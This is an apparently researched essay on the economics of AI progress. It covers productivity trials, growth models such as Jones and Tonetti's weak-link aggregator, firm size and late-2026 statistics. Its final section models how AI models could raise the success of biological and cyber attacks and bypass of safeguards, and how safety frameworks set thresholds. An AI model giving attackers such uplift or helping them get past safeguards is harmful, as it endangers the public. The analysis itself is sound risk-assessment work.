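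Suppose a report's value is the quality of its draft multiplied by the quality of the judgement behind it, and AI can only draft. A stronger analyst scores 0.8 for drafting and 0.9 for judgement, and a weaker one scores 0.4 and 0.6. Each uses AI if it drafts better than they do.

| Quality of AI's drafts | Stronger analyst's output | Weaker analyst's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
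| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If two analysts differ in drafting skill, only the weaker drafter has any use for AI at first. Once AI drafts better than both of them, further improvement is worth more to the one with better judgement. If that is the weaker drafter, AI could reverse their ranking.

The results therefore depend on which skills people still have to supply. With agents, understanding the problem seems to be an important one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Sessions by novices in the subject ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users from intermediate to expert. A background in coding mattered much less. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a session that went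 well may have made its user look more expert.

Skill at using AI may matter in its own right. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people teach themselves a technical subject with a language model. Their ability to draw out, filter and check the model's answers predicted who improved most, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Giving people maps of the subject's main concepts made the results more equal, so employers may have some control over how much workers' results differ.

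Smaller gaps in performance don't necessarily mean smaller gaps in pay. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that the experiments leave out several ways AI could affect inequality. For example, they give everyone in the treatment group the same tool and the same task, whereas employers decide who gets the tool and whom to hire. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) model the job market in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* and still expect AI to narrow wage inequality, because simpler tasks open more jobs to less skilled workers. The effect is smaller because these workers face the highest costs of adopting AI.

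### Judging a productivity study

A study's headline number is hard to interpret without knowing which models it tested and what the comparison group had. Noy and Zhang tested GPT-3.5, and METR's first trial used models from early 2025, so neither measures what a current agent is worth. The Microsoft engineers already had an AI assistant, while Merali's comparison group had none.

Whether a study finds a gain can depend on which outcome it measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, and a typical study used five of them. In METR's first trial, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, but they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain.

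Evidence of quality is most convincing when the person who judges the work didn't do it and has to live with the result. Outside graders meet only the first condition, and they often disagree. In Noy and Zhang's trial, the correlation between two graders' marks for the same text was 0.44. At Alibaba, AI raised customers' ratings on average but didn't reduce the share who came back with the same problem, so ratings alone would not have shown that the problems were no better solved.

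Finally, most trials give workers a tool without changing their jobs, so they don't measure any savings from passing a reorganisation threshold. Microsoft's engineers described running several pieces of work in parallel and taking on changes they would once have skipped, and a trial that times one fixed task can't measure either. Merali's flat grades have the same limitation, because people had the final say over every answer. A firm that let the strongest models write and had people only check the answers might see quality rise with each new release.

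## From single tasks to the whole economy

In the heat-pump example, the new model cuts the cost of a report by 73%, but national output won't rise by nearly that much. Research reports are a small part of what a country produces, some firms will keep writing them the old way, and better research on heat pumps does little good if there aren't enough electricians to install them. Multiplication is enough to account for the size of the market and the number of firms using AI, but accounting for shortages, such as too few electricians, requires a production function for the whole economy.

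### Share times saving

Suppose firms spend 1% of GDP on reports like this one and all of them get the 73% saving. The country can then produce everything it did before with about 0.7% less labour and equipment. This raises its total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined amount of labour and capital. Under Hulten's theorem, a small cost saving in an efficient economy raises total factor productivity by the size of the saving times the share of GDP spent on whatever became cheaper.

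The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in 2024. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a version with four factors:

productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work that AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving on each task

In the middle of the three scenarios, the calculation for the start of 2030 is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032. The 0.45 is the saving in logarithms, equivalent to a 36% cut in cost. A 36% saving on each task therefore raises the productivity of the whole economy by about 3%.

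A better model can raise the last three factors together, because it saves more on each task, can do more kinds of work and attracts more users. If each factor rises by a tenth, the total gain rises by a third. Even this simple rule can therefore produce convex returns, as long as there is still work AI doesn't affect and firms that don't use it.

Estimates made with the rule vary widely because economists disagree about the inputs. Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points over a decade, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

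Merali, who ran the experiment with 13 models, projected that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. In the experiment, task times fell by 8% for each year of progress in the models. Ten more years at that rate would cut them by 57%, a saving of 0.83 in logarithms. By the rule, people would have to use AI that good for about 36% of all paid work to raise productivity by 20%. That is three times the share in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario for 2030.

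In the middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, although total factor productivity is only about 3% higher. Most of the difference comes from the extra machines and computing that firms buy to take over work from people.

### What unlimited software would add

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small savings. As the cost of something approaches zero, the logarithm of the saving grows without limit, so the rule would predict unlimited output from free software. To avoid this, Jones and Tonetti combine tasks with a weak-link aggregator:

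Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each input. Each α sets how important its input is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is below one. The input amounts can grow without limit, unlike the qualities in Kremer's formula, which can't exceed 100%.

When σ is one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …

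Speeding up one task in an economy is like speeding up one stage of a journey. Even if that stage took no time at all, the journey would be shorter only by the time the stage used to take.

The size of each term follows from what each input earns. In a competitive market, an input's income is its marginal gain multiplied by the amount used. For the first input, this comes to a share s of total income, where s = (α₁/Y₁) ÷ (1/Y). So its term makes up the same share s of the sum on the right. If the supply of this input becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero. If the amounts of all the other inputs stay the same, the sum falls to (1 − s)/Y, and output becomes

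Y / (1 − s)

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Doubling the amount of software would achieve half that gain.

For other elasticities, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Jones and Tonetti apply this to software and, more speculatively, to all human cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
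|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Economists disagree on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, and published estimates range from below one to above one.

The 50% gain at an elasticity of one half assumes that other inputs stay the same. If AI did all cognitive work, the people and equipment that used to do it could move to other work. If they were equally useful there, the gain would be 125%. The 2% for software covers only the tasks that software does now. Cheap software that also helped firms automate other work would add more.

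The returns to any single input are concave, since doubling software gives half the gain that unlimited software could. But the returns to removing successive weak links are convex. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, an unlimited supply of inputs that earn half of all income doubles output. Output rises tenfold if those inputs earn 90% of income, and twentyfold if they earn 95%. An improvement that lets a model take over the last few kinds of work could therefore be worth far more than an equally large improvement made earlier.

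### Automation in the past and the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same aggregator to explain past growth. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose the cheaper one. When a firm switches to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The benefit comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people. The reorganisation thresholds in Demirer and colleagues' model work the same way.

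They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity at theirs. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but existing kinds of machines had still improved as they did, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87% less by 2023.

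The weakest part of this work is its measure of automation. The researchers asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the years. They call this measurement "heroic". Halving the automation rate cuts the 3.6-point gap to 0.1 points, and using an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the share of lost growth from 87% to 57%.

The projections add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks and output rises. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces more ideas. The projections cover two cases. In one, automation continues as it has across private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap between machines and workers was 9.5 points a year.

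The newest figures come from slides that Jones presented in May 2026. The charts don't give years for their points. If the years are the same as in the March paper, income per person in 2060 is only 15% higher in the first case than if growth had stayed at 2% a year. In the second case, growth reaches 7.3% a year by 2030 and 13% by 2040. The figures have changed with each version. Jones and Tonetti put the 2060 gain at 19% in January and 13% in March, and their March figure for growth in 2040 was 9.6%.

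In the March version of the fast case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Real economies would run into limits on energy or materials first, so the infinite income means only that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating. In the slow case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people always keep 3% of them.

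Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their own tasks each year, x is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks, the 3% is the economy's initial growth rate, and the 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), with σ at 0.3. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is about one in the slow case, where x is 1.7%, and about two in the fast case, where x is 4%. If σ were 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues assume, and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 1.3 even in the slow case, and growth would eventually explode without any speed-up in automation.

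### The case for faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, because a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Decades of data can't reflect what the last few years have revealed about AI, so automation could speed up much more than the historical record suggests.

Jones and Tonetti can point out that their fast case already assumes a sharp break with the past. Jones also cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But cars may be a poor guide, because a self-driving car does only one job, while a general-purpose model can improve at many kinds of work at once.

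Another objection is that AI systems could act as digital workers, which companies can add much faster than the human workforce grows, so labour would no longer be scarce. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this if machines can eventually do every task. They expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. That list would change a great deal if robots could soon do most physical work as well as people can. Human labour would then stop being the main weak link, and growth would depend on how fast companies could build and power robots.

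Companies may also find ways around bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a scarce input becomes expensive, which gives inventors a reason to look for a replacement. Jones and Tonetti could reply that inventors have always had this incentive, so the historical pace of automation already includes its effect. That is a good answer unless AI makes the search for replacements much faster.

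The critique also points out that people and AI often do a task together, but in the model, each task goes entirely to one or the other. The trials in which people worked faster with AI support this objection. Jones and Tonetti could split such a task into smaller ones, as they told ChatGPT to do with partly automated tasks. But if AI keeps making people better at the remaining work, workers will improve faster than the 0.5% a year the model assumes.

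The most important objection is that progress could accelerate without any increase in human effort if better AI speeds up the development of the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this would happen if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimate holds the number of researchers and the computing used for training fixed.

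They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, so the feedback was still below the threshold in September 2026. But it has been growing, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. It could also weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, or if AI can't help with some parts of research.

Even if AI research accelerates rapidly, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad ones that most paid work needs. A model could improve very quickly in the narrow capabilities but slowly in the broad ones. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research of all kinds adds little by 2030, even in their most extreme scenario, because new ideas take decades to have their full effect. They consider this estimate a lower bound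 because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

### Better workers and better organisations

The models so far treat the economy as one large producer. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, look instead at how AI could change the size of firms. They separate competence, how well a person or an AI does particular tasks, from coordination, how well that person or AI works with others.

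In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in each skill, which is the weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5.

An AI that scored 4 on both skills would be more than twice as competent as the average person working alone, but less competent than this firm. Adding copies of the AI wouldn't help, because they all have the same weaknesses.

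Output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where L is competence, m is the number of workers and c is coordination. The middle part is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last part is the cost of coordinating more people, as long as c is below one. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 workers.

Doubling competence doubles output per worker but doesn't change the firm's best size. Better coordination has a very different effect, shown here for a firm with a competence of 5.

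| Coordination | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.85 | 11 | 17.1 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| 1 or more | No limit | 28.8 or more |

The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so they work best in firms of six. As coordination approaches one, output per worker rises gradually, but the best firm size grows faster and faster. Beyond one, a larger firm is always more productive, so a giant firm made up mostly of AI agents can drive out its smaller competitors. AI replaces people gradually within mixed firms, but jobs can disappear suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones.

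The same model could therefore seem to have little effect on the economy for years and then transform it after a small gain in coordination. Imas and colleagues think current AI still coordinates poorly. They cite 2025 tests in which teams of AI agents failed 41% to 87% of tasks, though those agents are now old.

The paper explicitly presents these as scenarios that follow from its assumptions, not as forecasts. It also describes the formula in the example as somewhat ad hoc. The formula puts the threshold at exactly one, and nobody knows how to measure an actual AI system on that scale. Limited demand could also stop a firm from growing, even if its agents work well together.

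### Productivity and jobs in late 2026

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the whole year it rose by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. Recent growth therefore looks strong mainly because growth in the previous cycle was weak.

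Some of the evidence suggests that AI is raising productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, the information sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the whole economy's. The aleximas newsletter, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had said that AI's benefits were not yet visible in national statistics, but changed its view in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

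Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they say the faster productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, though they did most of their analysis in June. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) describes Federal Reserve research that attributes much of the improvement to more investment and heavier use of equipment and labour.

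Spending on AI also makes it harder to see the benefits of using AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, even if nobody later finds the computing useful. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributes almost all of the quarter's growth in investment to AI. Windfall Trust cites an estimate that the five largest cloud companies will invest $755 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025.

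The job figures are just as hard to interpret. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. But Carbonaro (2026) reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* that unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. If AI had caused widespread layoffs, unemployment should have risen. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by a million people over the year, which could explain both weak hiring and low unemployment.

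Workers' share of output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Korinek and colleagues' model predicts that this share will fall when AI takes over work, but higher profits from any other cause would also lower it.

The data count against one projection, Jones and Tonetti's fast case, in which income per person was already growing by more than 4% a year in 2020. Actual productivity growth since then has been well below that. The same acceleration could still happen later.

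We can't yet tell from economic statistics which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios is closest to reality, because the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027. In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030. An effect that small would be very hard to see, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points in a single revision. In the most extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

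Automation might show up in relative wages before it shows up in total output. In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work in 2030 is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay for other work is 34% higher. A fall in cognitive pay relative to other pay would be evidence of automation, although lower immigration could also raise pay in construction and similar jobs.

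## Estimating how a capability gain changes the chance of serious harm

An attack, like a research report, has steps that can fail, and a model that makes those steps more likely to succeed raises the expected harm. The arithmetic used for production therefore also applies to crime, sabotage and terrorism, but its inputs are much harder to find because attackers don't publish their failures and the worst kinds of attack have never happened.

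### The basic estimate

For one kind of attack,

expected harm per year = people who try × attempts per person × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × harm per success

Each s is the chance that an attacker gets through one stage of the attack, such as planning it or avoiding detection, given that they got through the earlier stages.

Suppose an attack has five stages, and attackers pass each of the first four 50% of the time and the fifth 2% of the time. An attempt then succeeds 0.125% of the time (0.5⁴ × 0.02), or once in 800 tries.

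| Change | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125% | 1 |
| The four easier stages rise from 50% to 60% | 0.26% | 2.1 times |
| The hard stage rises from 2% to 10% | 0.63% | 5 times |
| The four easier stages become certain | 2% | 16 times |
| The hard stage becomes certain | 6.25% | 50 times |

Raising any stage's probability by a tenth of its current value, whether from 50% to 55% or from 2% to 2.2%, raises the overall probability by a tenth. The hard stage still matters most because its probability has the most room to rise. It can increase fiftyfold from 2%, compared with at most a doubling for a stage at 50%.

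It therefore helps to know which stage of an attack a new model improves, because a large gain on a benchmark may come entirely from work that attackers could already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to look for the bottlenecks where a model's help would make a real difference.

Using the average pass rate for each stage can badly understate the risk. Suppose 2% of attackers are experts who always pass the hard stage, and nobody else ever does. If the experts also pass each of the other stages 90% of the time, 1.3% of all attempts succeed, ten times as many as in the first row of the table. The average pass rates could still be about 50% for the other stages and 2% for the hard one, because the experts are too few to change the averages much. Each s therefore has to be the pass rate among attackers who reached that stage.

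Multiplying the chance of success by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected yearly loss. If 200 people each try once a year and a success does $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $2.5 million a year. Increasing the success rate at the hard stage to 10% raises the expected loss to $12.5 million. The chance of at least one success in a year rises proportionally less, from 22% to 71%, because it can't exceed 100%. When successful attacks are very rare, the two measures rise by almost the same proportion.

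### Where harm differs from production

A firm can redo a bad report for little more than the price of another check, but an attacker who fails may be caught. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the attacker's career with probability d, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

At p = 0.125%, an attacker who keeps trying has an 11% chance of succeeding before being arrested if one failure in a hundred ends in arrest, but only a 1.2% chance if one in ten does. Better policing can therefore make a bigger difference than the fivefold gain on the hard stage. But attackers can practise some stages in private. If they can recognise a success, ten safe tries at the hard stage would raise their chance of passing it from 2% to 18%, by the formula for repeated attempts.

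Attackers also don't have to satisfy a client. A clumsy scam message only has to fool one of its recipients, so a model whose work a manager would reject may still be useful to a criminal. A model could therefore make some harms easier to cause before it adds much economic value in office work.

When attacks get easier, more people may try them. If a model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed and twice as many people try, expected harm rises tenfold. Similarly, a product attracts new buyers when it gets cheaper. Economists can observe that demand, but there is almost no data on how many people would try a new kind of attack.

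Defenders get better models too. In the five-stage attack, they could cancel the fivefold gain by cutting the attacker's chance of success at two of the easier stages from 50% to 22% each. In *A Mythos moment* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements expects the most advanced AI models to strengthen both cyberattacks and cyber defence, but warns that the costs may favour attackers. Much depends on who gets access to the best models and to enough computing power to run them.

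### Whether weak links make harm easier

Weak links slow the benefits of AI, but Jones argues that they may speed up the harm, because breaking a single one can do great damage. For example, someone could use a model that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, an input can be essential when it is scarce even if adding more of it would barely raise output. At an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited software would add only 2% to output, but losing 90% of software would cut output by 15%, and losing 99% would cut it by 66%.

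These figures measure the damage after a link breaks. They don't measure how likely an attacker is to break one, and an attack can also fail at its own weakest stage. In the five-stage example, even if a model made success certain at the four easier stages, 98% of attempts would still fail at the hard one.

The economy also rarely depends on a single object that somebody can break. There are many banks, power stations and copies of most programs, and people repair them. According to a July 2026 report on the American power grid, summarised on the *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

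Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage depends on how the targets are arranged. If the attacker needs to breach just one of 1,000 targets, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being breached, the attacker has a 63% chance of success. If the attacker has to breach both a system and its independent backup, each with a 1% chance of being breached, the chance of success is 0.01%.

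Jones's argument is therefore strongest for targets without backups and for attackers who lack only one skill, which AI then supplies. Attackers who lack several skills have to wait for AI to improve at all of them, much as firms do. Probably far more would-be attackers lack several skills than lack only one, but those who lack only one could become dangerous after one modest gain.

### A risk model for biological attacks

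Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. In the GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tries to convert such test results into a yearly risk. The report covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic.

Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could do the technical work, the share who could carry out the plan without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates these factors from population statistics, past terrorist plots, natural epidemics, interviews and surveys.

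He then considers an AI model that passes two tests. It enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the technical work, and it helps them write plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The last column of the table gives the product of his central estimates, to show where the risk comes from.

| Group | People | Could do the technical work, without and with AI | Would try each year, per million, without and with AI | Share of total risk, without and with AI |
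|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 74%, 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 19%, 60% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 6%, 18% |

The model raises the number of people capable of such an attack from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per life, the value a US government agency uses, the additional deaths amount to a loss of roughly $100 billion a year. These estimates don't account for any safeguards.

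The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are in groups less likely to try. Righetti also assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try once AI makes success look more realistic. Without that assumption, his central estimates give a lower yearly risk of about 0.7%.

The effects of skill and willingness multiply. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when the graduates' technical success rate is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when their willingness is raised to one in a million. Raising both brings the total above 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure skill, but nobody has a comparable way to measure willingness, so some of the most important numbers in the model have the least evidence.

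Righetti's 90% ranges are therefore very wide. His range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar to his or somewhat lower, including 0.6% a year for the risk with AI. They had read his reasoning first, so their agreement supports his estimates less than it would if they had worked independently.

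### Nine risk models for cyberattacks

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data, but GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might lead to harm. The most detailed set of models comes from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, whose *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments spying on well-defended targets.

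They use the basic estimate above almost exactly. For each scenario, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of passing each stage and the damage from a success. They take the stages from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. After estimating each factor without AI, they ask how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular problems on two cybersecurity benchmarks. A simulation then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible losses.

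Murray and colleagues asked nine human experts about only one of their nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses from amateurs' fraudulent emails rose by the largest proportion, which fits what language models are good at. No single factor explained most of the change across the scenarios. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, and the simulated experts gave the danger of detection as one reason.

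Losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable governments and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but Murray and colleagues also found that a flaw in the method lowered the average. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower than those in the original data, so they left out rare, very large losses.

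The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. They also treat every stage as either a complete success or a complete failure. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Comparisons between scenarios are more useful, because an error that affects every scenario equally won't change their order.

### How far to trust expert estimates

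Small errors can multiply just as small capability gains do. The ransomware model has ten factors, and if an expert overestimates each by 20%, the resulting estimate will be 6.2 times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, but an expert who is generally alarmed or relaxed about AI will tend to err in the same direction on every factor.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts'. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure supplied for attackers without it, perhaps because they overlooked that figure.

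Another approach is to ask experts and forecasters to estimate the total risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, although most participants hadn't expected AI to do so until after 2030.

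A later survey found the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which novices tried three basic laboratory tasks. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 16%.

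So AI did well on a written test sooner than experts expected, but helped beginners with lab work less than they expected. Their estimates of risk depend on both judgements, yet learning the trial's result hardly changed those estimates. The median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 people who answered again didn't change their figure.

When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak only about doubled, to 0.7%. It should have risen fivefold if novices posed all of the risk and nothing else changed. But the definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, and Righetti's model attributes most of today's deliberate risk to trained biologists. The forecasters could therefore have been consistent, or they could have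 been adjusting a vague number by a modest amount. The survey results don't show which.

Expert estimates are still useful for comparing policies, because the same experts estimate the risk with and without them. In the first survey, the median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do the technical work. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen customers and orders. An expert whose estimates are all three times too high would still be right about the proportional reduction.

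### How a gradual gain becomes a yes-or-no decision

In these models, risk rises gradually as AI improves, but a company either adds a set of safeguards or doesn't. Safeguards cost money and obstruct legitimate users such as biologists and security researchers, so they are worth adding only when they prevent enough harm.

In the five-stage attack, with 200 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, each percentage point added to the hard stage's success rate raises the expected yearly loss by $1.25 million. Suppose safeguards cost $3 million a year and keep nine in ten attackers from using the model. They pay for themselves once the model would raise the hard stage's success rate above about 4.7%. A model that raises it to 4.6% would therefore be released without safeguards, and each attempt would have a 0.29% chance of success. A slightly better model that raises it to 4.8% would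 be released with safeguards, and the average chance would be 0.14%. The more capable model is safer to release in this case, and risk can be highest just below the threshold for adding safeguards.

AI companies set such thresholds in published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks have served as a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

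One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, the company promises filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, continual testing for ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Another threshold concerns new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise need.

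The policy doesn't set a pass mark for "significantly", and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which tests it will use to judge this. A fixed pass mark would be easier for outsiders to enforce, but it could become meaningless if models scored full marks on a test without posing the danger the test was meant to detect.

When developers are unsure what a model can do, they have reason to add safeguards early, because missing a real danger usually does more harm than adding safeguards too soon. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic measured a 2.53-fold uplift in one trial. *AI and Biological Risk* recounts that the company considered this low enough to keep the risk acceptable but too high to rule out that the model had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's decision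 to apply those safeguards as a precaution. This judgement gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a danger. If six successive models each raise the chance of passing a stage by 30%, no single increase looks alarming, but together they raise the chance almost fivefold. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

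Murray and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind measure capabilities instead of risk. A company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce a risk it hasn't estimated, and it may miss capabilities that are dangerous in combination. If an attack has four stages, raising the chance of success at each from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, even if no single gain is large enough to cross a threshold. But a full risk estimate depends on the expert judgements that have proved unreliable, so it is probably best for a company to use an estimate to choose its thresholds and then test for the capabilities directly.

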